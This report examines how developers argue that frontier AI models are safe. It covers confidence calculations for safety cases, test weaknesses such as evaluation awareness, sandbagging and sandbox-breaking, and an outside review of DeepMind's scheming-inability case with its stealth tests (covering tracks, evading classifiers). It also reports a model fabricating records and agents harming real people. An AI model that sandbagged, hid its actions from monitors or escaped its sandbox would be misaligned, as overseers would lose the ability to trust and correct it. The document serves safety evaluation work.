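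*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried the calculation on one small part of a cyber safety case. The claim was that the company would take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack. This depended on the company detecting the attack within a day, revising the safety case within five days, and shutting down the model within one more day. The argument had seven parts, including the supporting assumptions. To be 95% confident in the claim, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each part. With illustrative figures of 60% to 90% for the parts, confidence in the claim was about 17%.

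More careful arithmetic would not solve another problem with the example. If the monitoring might be too slow, someone has to estimate how much harm an undetected attack would do, but nobody can say much about an attack they haven't imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers may have to emphasize resilience more, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm they did not predict.

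### What a second line of argument adds

Confidence can rise when two arguments support the same claim in different ways. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods miss problems independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.

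The risk analysis for a later accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, used several arguments in this way. The first was that any microscopic black hole would evaporate. The second was that if it did not, it would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, and we would then already know from similar black holes made by cosmic rays whether they were dangerous. The third was that even if both of these arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars showed that black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. A mistake about evaporation would not undermine the other two arguments.

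How much confidence a second piece of evidence adds depends on how independent it is of the first, as with a second team of reviewers. An AI developer might offer a hacking test and a study with human volunteers as separate evidence that a model gives attackers no useful help. If the same team chose unrealistic tasks for both, the two results could be wrong for the same reason.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by multiplying the result by confidence that the two lines are adequate and independent. If that is 90%, overall confidence falls from 99.5% to 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. If the only doubt is about independence, adding favourable evidence should not reduce confidence in this way. Even when the two lines overlap completely, the stronger one still gives 95%, as they say elsewhere in the same report. A 90% chance of 99.5% and a 10% chance of 95% average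 out at about 99%, which is more sensible.

### Using numbers to direct the work

Barrett and colleagues think that numbers may be useful even if nobody trusts the final figure. The estimates the argument relies on usually come from expert judgement that outsiders can't reproduce. One of their proposals is to have language models play the experts in the Delphi method, where experts give separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Anybody could then run the process again and read the reasoning. This would make the estimates easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate, since language models tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

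They also propose a way to decide which doubts to investigate first. Doubts about the logic of the argument, or that could force major changes, come before the rest. The others get a score:

(probability that the doubt is correct + gain in confidence if it is not) / effort to investigate

In the seven-day example, one doubt was that attackers had gone undetected for weeks in the past, and the other was that managers under commercial pressure might refuse to shut the model down. With illustrative figures, the doubt about detection scored (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6, or 1.38, and the doubt about managers scored (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8, or 0.85, so the team would start with detection. The gains in confidence, 0.08 and 0.03, were too small to affect either score much. Developers can weight the terms differently, and Barrett and colleagues advise them to check how much the ranking depends on the weights.

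### The dispute over quantified confidence

In 2017 Graydon and his colleague Michael Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They changed some of the numbers in the inventors' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results. One example was an argument that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When they cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Some other methods average the confidence in separate subclaims, so the result can stay high when 19 subclaims are strong and one is almost certainly false.

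Graydon and Holloway also complained that the inventors usually illustrated their methods with examples but did not test them with experiments or historical cases. They concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby replied that these methods combine judging whether an argument is sound with measuring how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, people first check the logic and deal with the known doubts, and calculate confidence only if the argument passes. A case with a 0.01% chance of having a complete hazard list would not reach that calculation. When they replied, Bloomfield and Rushby had not tried their own method on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

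When they did so in 2025, they had largely given up their earlier rules of multiplying confidence or adding doubts, because the results are too low and hardly depend on the shape of the argument. They now recommend those rules only for certain kinds of step, and their new method uses a different calculation for each kind. For separate hazards, it averages the confidence for each hazard, weighted by how much of the concern that hazard accounts for, and multiplies the result by the confidence that the list of hazards is complete. In the hazard example, if confidence that the list is complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety would fall from 89.9% to almost zero.

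This answers the most extreme examples, but an average can still hide a less obvious weakness. Suppose a safety case covers 20 equally important hazards, with 99% confidence for 19 of them and 70% for the other. A reviewer might accept all 20 claims as sound, and the average would be 97.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby would say that the numbers are there to draw attention to the weak claim, but a reader who looks only at the average won't see it.

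Both supporters and critics of expressing confidence in numbers can point to disasters. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which American officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. A number might have prevented the confusion. They also mention the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on risk figures that were far too low while engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather.

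Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, one viewed quantitative methods favourably, 13 viewed them negatively, and five had no clear opinion. One difficulty raised in the interviews was that an analyst who calculates a confidence figure must then ask how far to trust it. Two reviewers for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* tried weighing evidence with probabilities. They found that this made them examine the evidence more carefully, but that the outputs "were not directly useful".

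Bloomfield and Rushby have shown that their method can avoid some absurd answers, but not that cases it rates at 99% are right 99% of the time. To check this, somebody would have to collect such cases and follow what happened to the systems. By the rule of three, about 300 cases with no false top claims would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 are false. AI developers have published far fewer safety cases than that, and a false claim counts against the method only if somebody discovers that it is false.

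## Why tests of an AI model may fail to reveal a false safety claim

Developers mostly rely on tests to find out whether a safety claim is false, but a dangerous model can pass a test. Suppose a test exposes a dangerous model only if the tasks require the dangerous skill, the testers get the model to perform at its best, and the model does not hold back. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the test has about a 51% chance of exposing the danger. A developer who was 70% confident in the safety claim before the test should be only 83% confident after the model passes.

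Repeating a test does little to reveal a false safety claim if the tasks do not require the dangerous skill, because a dangerous model will pass 30,000 trials as easily as 300.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that it has become harder to test models reliably before release. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release.

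### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that a developer who calls a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on tests somebody built. The score supports the claim only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its users think it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that builders of language model tests define what they want to measure, measure only that, and justify their claim to have done so. Batalis's *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) compares safety tests to laboratory experiments, where a careful reader asks what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports.

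A test that counts refusals as successes gives a perfect score to a model that refuses every question about suicide, even though that model gives no help to a person in crisis. Asking more questions cannot expose this failure. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure needless refusals as well as harmful compliance.

Testing a model with single messages can also miss a harmful purpose that only the whole conversation reveals. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes Anthropic's example of a user who is planning a romance scam but claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a partner with money. Each question may look harmless. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and adapt to the answers, and failing the tested model if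 it responds badly at any point.

A test can also miss a problem because of its questions or its grader. A model may have seen the questions during training, so Anthropic recommends new and varied ones. An AI grader may mark harmful instructions as safe because they come with a warning. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, a test that produces only one will miss the problem half the time. Anthropic wants developers to check graders against human experts and to publish their test settings and statistical uncertainty.

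A test that is easier than a real attack can sometimes support a safety argument better than a realistic one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built to test hacking. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems in every completed run. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These differences make it harder to conclude that the models could break into a well-defended company. They would strengthen an inability argument, because a model that failed this easier test would probably fail against defenders too. But failing would not show that a model is unable to attack the many real companies whose old, badly maintained systems may be easier to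 attack than AISI's hardened network.

Developers can also use the weakness of a test to discount a bad result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which a version of the model without safeguards ran influence campaigns. This version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second level of concern about harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated, with scores too high to be informative, and partly because the targets were simulated people. The second objection is reasonable, but it would apply equally to a low score, because a model that cannot persuade simulated people might still persuade real ones.

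### Failing to draw out what a model can do

Even with the right task, a capable model may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Getting a model's best performance is called elicitation. In AISI's network test, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half of the successful runs would have counted as failures. AISI thinks a bigger budget, better software around the model, or human guidance could improve the results.

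OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier tests prompted models as a user would prompt a chatbot, which reveals little about an agent that can run programs and correct its mistakes over many hours. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* calls for better elicitation and quotes one developer's argument that a model without the skills to solve certain hacking exercises is unlikely to give experts meaningful help. That may be true, but it assumes that elicitation was good.

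Good elicitation takes a lot of work, and *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts weaker methods if the developer is running the full test properly by the time a model becomes dangerous. This is sensible when a model is far below the danger level, but the developer must know roughly how much better the model would do with full elicitation and how quickly new models are improving. Otherwise, the first dangerous model may get only the weaker test.

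### Models that recognize the test

A claim about how a model behaves faces a further problem, evaluation awareness. The model may recognize that it is in a test and behave differently as a result. The blogger nostalgebraist put the worry plainly after reading Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. If the model were deceptive, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, asked, "wouldn't you have observed the same things you're reporting here?" If so, the tests had no chance of exposing the deception. (nostalgebraist doubted that Claude was deceptive, but mostly for reasons that did not come from the system card.)

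In April 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how often Claude Mythos Preview recognized that it was being tested. An AI investigator put the model into simulated scenarios, and the researchers excluded transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing or monitoring. They looked for signs of recognition in what the model wrote and in its internal activity, which a separate tool translated into short descriptions. They found such signs in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of those turns the model did not mention a test in its written output. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

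For comparison, only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions at Anthropic, or roughly 0.3%, showed hidden signs that the model thought it was being tested. The gap between this rate and the audit's suggests that the model often had good reason to suspect a test during the audit. But ordinary coding is very different from the tense situations in the audit, and Anthropic concedes that false suspicion might be more common in real high-stakes situations.

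The share of turns also understates the problem, because recognition in one turn can affect the rest of a conversation. About 29% of conversations contained some unspoken recognition. Both figures are imprecise. A second method of reading the model's internal activity was noisy and agreed only weakly with the first.

Later models seem to recognize tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema relays Anthropic's figures for several of them. An AI judge found that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated a situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, because they count whole transcripts and use a different method. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2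 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

### What changes when a model stops recognizing the test

A model can recognize a test without changing its behaviour, and the test is then as severe as if the model had not recognized it. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to alter the model's recognition of the test and see whether its behaviour changes.

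Anthropic's researchers did this with an early version of Mythos Preview. They recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of similar prompts, such as one in which an agent realizes it is in a test and one in which it doesn't. The difference between the two recordings gave them a direction in that activity that they could suppress. They did the same for being monitored and for behaving differently when observed. As a control, they also suppressed unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

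With the relevant directions suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. It mainly became more willing to help people with harmful requests. Deception increased less, with no transcript scoring above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The model still misbehaved less than the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.

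The original audit therefore probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but not by enough to reverse the comparison with older models. The true effect could be larger, because some recognition may have survived the suppression, even though the researchers made it about as strong as they could without garbling the output. The effect could be smaller if suppressing the idea of being monitored made the model less careful in general.

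cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of this effect. The omission matters, because the 43% figure alone is compatible with very different conclusions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test conversations, recognizes 43% of them as tests, and never misbehaves in those. If the other conversations are similar, its rate when it does not recognize the test is about 1.75%, which is a modest correction. But Mythos Preview was especially likely to recognize scenarios about resisting shutdown or acting with great freedom when the stakes were high. If a model recognizes nearly every scenario of that kind, its good behaviour in them is almost no evidence of what it would do in a real one. Anthropic found no obvious difference in Mythos Preview's scores on those scenarios, which is mildly reassuring.

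A fall in bad behaviour over several models is similarly hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 and its public version also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, so some of the fall could come from better recognition of tests. But recognition is probably not the whole explanation, because Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios, with almost the same awareness score in the audit as Mythos 5.1.

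Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they will be assessed. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that believes it is in a test of hacking skill might treat a warning as an obstacle. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models, even though its failure rates were misleading.

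### Sandbagging

A model that recognizes a test of its capabilities might sandbag, or deliberately do badly, to seem less dangerous. If it sandbags successfully, the test has almost no chance of revealing the hidden capability, however realistic the tasks are. A high score is still informative, since a model cannot fake a skill it lacks. But sandbagging can make low scores misleading, and these are the evidence needed to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities.

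GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results show how hard it is to tell whether a model is holding back on tests. On OpenAI's own tests, it did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some and slightly better on the most demanding ones. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found improvements in some areas and declines in others. thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and held back. The results could also differ because the evaluators used different tests, and a model can improve at one kind of biology task without improving at another. To find out, someone would have to change the model's ability or motive to hold back and then measure its scores again.

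Anthropic reports that monitoring of Mythos 5.1's work inside the company found no sandbagging. This is some evidence against frequent, clumsy sandbagging, but a model that sandbagged skillfully would leave few signs. In AISI's auditing game, the blue team recommended releasing Cedar, a model that the red team had trained to sandbag.

### When the released system differs from the tested one

An audit cannot find a failure that occurs only in conditions the audit leaves out. For example, a model's behaviour may change when users give it tools, long-term memory or other AI agents to work with. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios, many of them designed to tempt the model into bad behaviour, but Anthropic lists seven blind spots. The audit included few very long tasks, in which a model may be talked into something harmful over many turns,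 and most sessions were in English. When a scenario called for several AI agents, the investigator played all the others, which may not reproduce how real agents interact.

Testing a model with everything it will have after release can be dangerous. AISI used to give agents internet access in some hacking tests, because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that in a few runs, the agents acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work only after tightening the controls. Anthropic has temporarily stopped many tests that involve internet access. These decisions were sensible, but a test without internet access is weaker evidence about a product that has it.

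Sometimes the tested model is not the released one. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluator METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model. This makes the test conservative for a claim that the model lacks some research ability, but less helpful for a claim that it behaves well, because later training may have changed its behaviour for better or worse.

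### When a new model inherits an old result

Testing an older model, however severely, cannot reveal a skill that only a newer model has. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every run on AISI's simulated network, but both of its successors succeeded in every completed run. Anyone who had relied on the older model's result to predict theirs would have been badly wrong.

Developers release models too often to write every safety argument from scratch. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described what had changed since its previous assessment of the risk that a model would act against its developers' intentions, and treated five of the eight main claims as unchanged. thezvi considers this acceptable for now, but fears that Anthropic will keep using an argument after it has stopped being believable, by dismissing each small change in turn. If each release brings only a 3% chance that a particular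 claim has become false, the chance that it is false after ten releases is about 26%.

Experience with earlier models is still some evidence about current ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 gives it as one reason to think that a severe hidden fault is unlikely in the current models. The report also acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which would make that experience a poor guide. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews an earlier Anthropic report, is limited to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

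Tests can also go out of date. OpenAI warns that one generation of models may find a simulated environment realistic while the next easily recognizes it as artificial. A developer who reuses a test to keep results comparable may therefore get results that aren't comparable, because the newer model recognized the simulation and the older one didn't.

### How developers can make the tests more severe

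**Fine-tuning** deals best with poor elicitation and sandbagging. Testers train the model on correct solutions and see whether its score jumps, as Cedar's did in AISI's game. But fine-tuning did not expose the game's other sandbagger, and testers may not have correct solutions for tasks that no human can do. It also changes the model slightly. A high score afterwards shows that the original had the ability or could easily gain it, but the trained copy's behaviour is poor evidence of how the original will behave.

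**Interpretability**, the study of a model's internal activity, can reveal that a model recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. Experiments that suppress this recognition can estimate its effect on behaviour. These methods partly restore the severity of behavioural tests. They matter more as models become harder to oversee through their written reasoning, a trend that AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describe. But Anthropic's two methods of detecting recognition agreed only weakly, so a developer cannot yet treat the absence of internal signs of recognition as proof that the model believed the situation was real.

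**More realistic tests** are better proxies for real use and make a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them from the same point. For tasks involving tools, another model simulates the tools' outputs, using records from the original session. An inconsistent output can still reveal that the session is a test. Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly in its audits, partly because one model's transcript may look unnatural to another.

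Real conversations also rarely include the situations that worry people most. OpenAI therefore has AI agents search for them by changing the task and the environment in response to what the tested model does. In one failure they found, a model made up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. When the agents find a failure that existing tests missed, OpenAI turns it into a fixed test that it can run on later models.

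**Evidence from use** avoids the artificial surroundings of a test, because the tools, users and consequences are real. It can also reveal failures too rare for a test to catch. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, for instance, it found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. But the evidence arrives only after people have started using the model, and monitors may miss some failures. Developers can limit the danger by using a model internally first, though OpenAI cautions that its researchers' work may not resemble what other users do.

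Testers cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so they can only simulate one. A model that recognizes the simulation could behave well in every test and throughout months of ordinary use. To argue that such a model is safe, its developer would need a strong inability or control argument, or a much better understanding of the model's internal activity than anyone has today.

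## An outside team attacks Google DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument appeared in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. In April 2026 an outside team published a long attack on the argument. AI safety cases rarely get this much scrutiny, and the attack shows which parts of a safety case fail first.

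### The argument, claim by claim

DeepMind did not try to show that Gemini had good intentions. It argued that even a badly intentioned Gemini would lack the skills to do severe damage:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

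Stealth here means a model's ability to evade oversight. Situational awareness means its ability to work out and use facts about its own setting, such as which file controls what it is allowed to do. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates the argument and lists the three threats behind it: a scheming model might sabotage code, research or people's decisions.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and each premise rests on smaller claims. DeepMind compared the model to an employee to show that a schemer needs great stealth. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to hide its actions as well as those few people could. DeepMind then tested Gemini to show that it lacks the necessary skills. The table lists the argument's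 most basic claims and the doubts about them that the reviewers credit to DeepMind itself.

| Claim | Doubts that DeepMind named |
|---|---|
| Humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | None |
| Models resemble humans in the ways that matter for oversight | A model might have other superhuman skills, act too fast for people to respond, or get more opportunities to do harm |
| The company will oversee models at least as closely as people | There may be too much AI-written code to review, and cost pressure may weaken oversight |
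| A scheming model needs at least basic situational awareness | None |
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming takes | The tests may be too hard or too specific |
| Gemini does worse than humans on the stealth tests | There were few human testers and their scores varied a lot; Gemini may be able to do better than it did |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | The tests may be too hard or too specific |
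| Gemini fails the awareness tests | Gemini may be able to do better than it did, for example if it was sandbagging |

DeepMind's safety case requires Gemini to lack at least one of the two skills, not both, which makes the case much easier to satisfy. If there is an 80% chance that Gemini lacks the stealth it would need, and an independent 80% chance that it lacks the awareness, there is a 96% chance that it lacks at least one. If either skill alone were enough to cause severe harm, Gemini would have to lack both, and the chance of that would be 64%. The 96% figure assumes that the two results are independent, but a model that was sandbagging could make both wrong at once.

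### The sixteen tests

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and gave Gemini 50 attempts at each. Gemini solved two of the five and two of the eleven. The reviewers later judged how much each stealth result supports the claim that Gemini lacks the stealth of the best humans:

| Stealth test | Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover Your Tracks | Do something forbidden and remove the traces | Rarely succeeded | Useful support |
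| Classifier Evasion | Word prohibited content so that a monitor misses it | Rarely succeeded | Useful support |
| Strategic Rule Breaking | Close customer support tickets faster by breaking rules without getting caught | Rarely succeeded | Limited support |
| Decision Sabotage | Steer a person's decision without the person noticing | About 44%, similar to humans | Weak evidence against |
| Oversight Pattern | Detect and exploit a pattern in the supervision | About 35%, similar to humans | Weak evidence against |

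Most of the awareness tests give the model a task it cannot finish until it notices and changes something about its own setup. In one, the task needs a longer answer than a setting allows the model to write at a time. Gemini did best on a test where it had to give itself access to a disabled tool, succeeding in 42% of attempts. It failed all 50 attempts on eight of the eleven tests.

A model that fails all 50 attempts may still have the skill, since one that succeeds 2% of the time would fail all 50 about 36% of the time. Whether a 2% success rate is dangerous depends on the skill. A model that tries to cover its tracks and fails may expose itself, but a model that fails to notice a useful setting has only failed at its task, and nobody will stop it from trying again. The reviewers noted at the start that DeepMind treats each skill as something a model either has or lacks, but they ran out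 of time to develop the point.

### How the reviewers worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* took six people about four person-months. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which explained what it meant by the top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The team worked from published documents and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

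The outside team used the Assurance 2.0 method, under which a single unanswered doubt leaves the top claim unsupported. One member, Robin Bloomfield, had devised the method with John Rushby. The team listed 20 doubts about the argument's logic and credited ten of them to DeepMind. We can't infer from this overlap how many doubts both teams missed, because the outside team had read DeepMind's list before making its own.

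Under this method, the ten doubts DeepMind had published were enough for its case to fail, before the reviewers added any of their own. DeepMind had called those doubts important but expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind accepted the remaining risk, and objected that it had neither estimated the risk nor explained why it was acceptable. The objection is fair, but a developer that had not disclosed the same doubts would have looked better at first, so the overall verdict of "incomplete" is less informative about the case than the individual objections are.

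### Harm without a threshold, and a system without a boundary

DeepMind's paper never defines "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to set their own threshold and chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

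This attack is a request for information and gives no evidence for or against the claim. It still matters, because nobody can say what would refute a claim about severe harm without knowing how much harm counts as severe. DeepMind could state a threshold in one sentence, but a low threshold would make it harder to defend the claim that ordinary oversight prevents such harm.

Describing the system that the case covers would take much more work. DeepMind wrote of "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products that billions of people use. It also didn't say which tools, permissions and memory the model would have, or who would check its work. The reviewers drew up their own description of the system, with eleven components, and complained that DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model.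 That is slightly unfair, since DeepMind ran the tests with software that prompts the model to plan and reflect on its progress. But each test was a single session, whereas a deployed model may build up knowledge over many sessions.

The reviewers' underlying objection is that a model's surroundings could supply the skills it lacks. A prompt might tell the model where it is running and what it has access to, so it would not have to work this out. A series of harmless-looking steps might add up to something no monitor would flag, even if the model has no special talent for concealment. If so, a model could fail DeepMind's tests and still have enough of both skills, which would weaken the inference from the test results to the conclusion.

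They also described routes to severe harm that require less capability than DeepMind assumed. In one, which requires neither skill, an engineer gives a coding assistant access to systems close to live services, and the assistant changes some settings. A colleague approves the change without seeing the danger, and a surge in traffic then brings down cloud services that hospitals and airlines depend on. In another, a model slightly weakens a monitoring program, and a more capable successor exploits the weakness months later. They rated the plausibility of the first kind of route as moderate and the second as low to moderate but rising. These ratings are their own judgements, and they did not demonstrate any of the routes.

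The claim that scheming takes at least "basic" situational awareness also has little support. DeepMind presented it as expert consensus and cited two works. The reviewers found that one supports the need for some awareness but does not specify how much, and that the other also discusses ways for models to go wrong without any. A deliberate schemer does seem to need some knowledge of its situation, but if it needs less than DeepMind's tests require, failing them is only weak evidence that a model cannot scheme.

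### Do accidents refute a claim about sabotage?

The claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm has the least support of any in the case. DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found neither in the paper, only the short comparison with employees. The reviewers went looking for counterexamples and put most weight on two:

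- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's met it. One case is enough to refute a claim that something "cannot" happen, so DeepMind's claim is false as worded.

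But DeepMind's argument about scheming needs only a narrower claim, that people trying to cause severe harm cannot get past ordinary oversight unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they are doing. Accidents like the faulty update do not refute this, because the employees who released it had no harmful intent to hide. A saboteur would have had to find a change that would crash millions of computers, know that the company's checks would miss it, and give no sign of knowing.

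Accidents do make the narrower claim less believable, because they show that one change can pass a company's checks and do billions of dollars of damage before anyone can reverse it. A saboteur who knew of such a weakness would have to hide it only until the change went out, and could afterwards call it a mistake. Finding the weakness is the difficult part, and it takes technical skill more than stealth. DeepMind had itself noted that superhuman coding might let a model do harm without much stealth.

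The review mentions a better counterexample only once, in an appendix, where it lists "the Société Générale case" alongside the two accidents. This is presumably the 2008 affair in which the trader Jérôme Kerviel hid enormous unauthorized bets behind fictitious trades and the French bank lost €4.9 billion. Kerviel was trying to make money, but he concealed the bets deliberately, the bank had ordinary oversight, and the loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind could reply that Kerviel was unusually good at hiding things because he had worked in the department that processed trades. But if a fairly junior trader counts as having "top human-level" stealth, the standard is lower than it sounds, and a model might reach it sooner.

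How much the accidents weaken the safety case therefore depends on which claim DeepMind was making. The text of its paper is about harm from scheming, but its top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm at all, even if misaligned. The reviewers took the broad wording to be intentional, on the theory that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If they are right, CrowdStrike is directly relevant, because a model that made a similar mistake would cause severe harm without hiding anything. If DeepMind meant only scheming, the accidents weaken its reasoning about oversight but not the rest of the case. The accidents do not show, on either reading, that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause such harm.

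### How much the test results support

Two of the reviewers judged how strongly each set of results supports the claims based on it. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacks the abilities the tests measure, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities it would need in a real deployment. They gave no numbers, because too much would have depended on personal judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that "moderate" means the results are four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and "weak" means one and a half times. Someone who was 70% confident in a claim beforehand would still become more confident, rising to 90% on moderate evidence and 78% on weak evidence.

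The awareness results are weaker evidence than eleven different tests would provide, because nine of them depend on the same insight, that the model must edit a configuration file. The other two involve a broken tool and a set of logs, so the reviewers count about three different tests. This is one of their best findings because anyone can check it against DeepMind's descriptions.

The reviewers also point out that a model might fail these tests because it gives up too soon or handles tools badly, even though it understands its situation. DeepMind's partial answer is that a model that gives up too soon would probably be bad at sabotage too. But developers are working hard to make models more persistent and better with tools. If these weaknesses were hiding a model's understanding, the next model might pass without understanding its situation any better. The reviewers have a similar worry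 about the whole case, since the abilities to plan and to understand people make a model both more useful and better at scheming.

Sandbagging is harder to assess. DeepMind admitted that it might have affected the results, and the reviewers count the lack of proof that it didn't as one of the main gaps. No developer could supply such proof at present, so requiring it is too strict. But DeepMind could have fine-tuned a copy of the model on solved examples, which sometimes exposes sandbagging, and it would be reasonable to ask for that. Sandbagging would be a particular problem here because a model that recognized an awareness test and deliberately failed it would have exactly the skills that the test was meant to rule out.

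DeepMind called its pass marks "somewhat arbitrary" and wrote that its human scores "should be taken with a pinch of salt". The reviewers treat these admissions as signs of poor quality control, but they could equally reflect honest research. They also gave the reviewers more to attack.

### The three counter-cases

The reviewers assembled many of these objections into three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion.

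One objection, to the safety case's reliance on tests, has six parts, and the reviewers consider any one of them sufficient if it is strong enough. Two of the parts are sandbagging and the narrow range of tests. Another is the familiar point that behavioural tests alone cannot show a failure probability as low as one in a billion. That is true, but it would defeat any safety case that rests on behavioural tests, however good, so it is no reason to think worse of this one.

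The counter-case about human oversight does more damage, and of the three it is the hardest for DeepMind to answer without new evidence. It undercuts the claim that a schemer would need the stealth of the best humans, because the stealth required depends on how closely people are watching. If they stop checking carefully, a clumsy model could succeed. DeepMind calls its case an inability argument, which should hold without any safeguards, but this dependence on oversight makes it partly a control argument, which needs evidence that the controls work. The reviewers found no such evidence, and they found evidence to the contrary in DeepMind's own tests of decision sabotage, where models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. They also expect oversight to weaken as staff come to trust the models and face more output than they can read.

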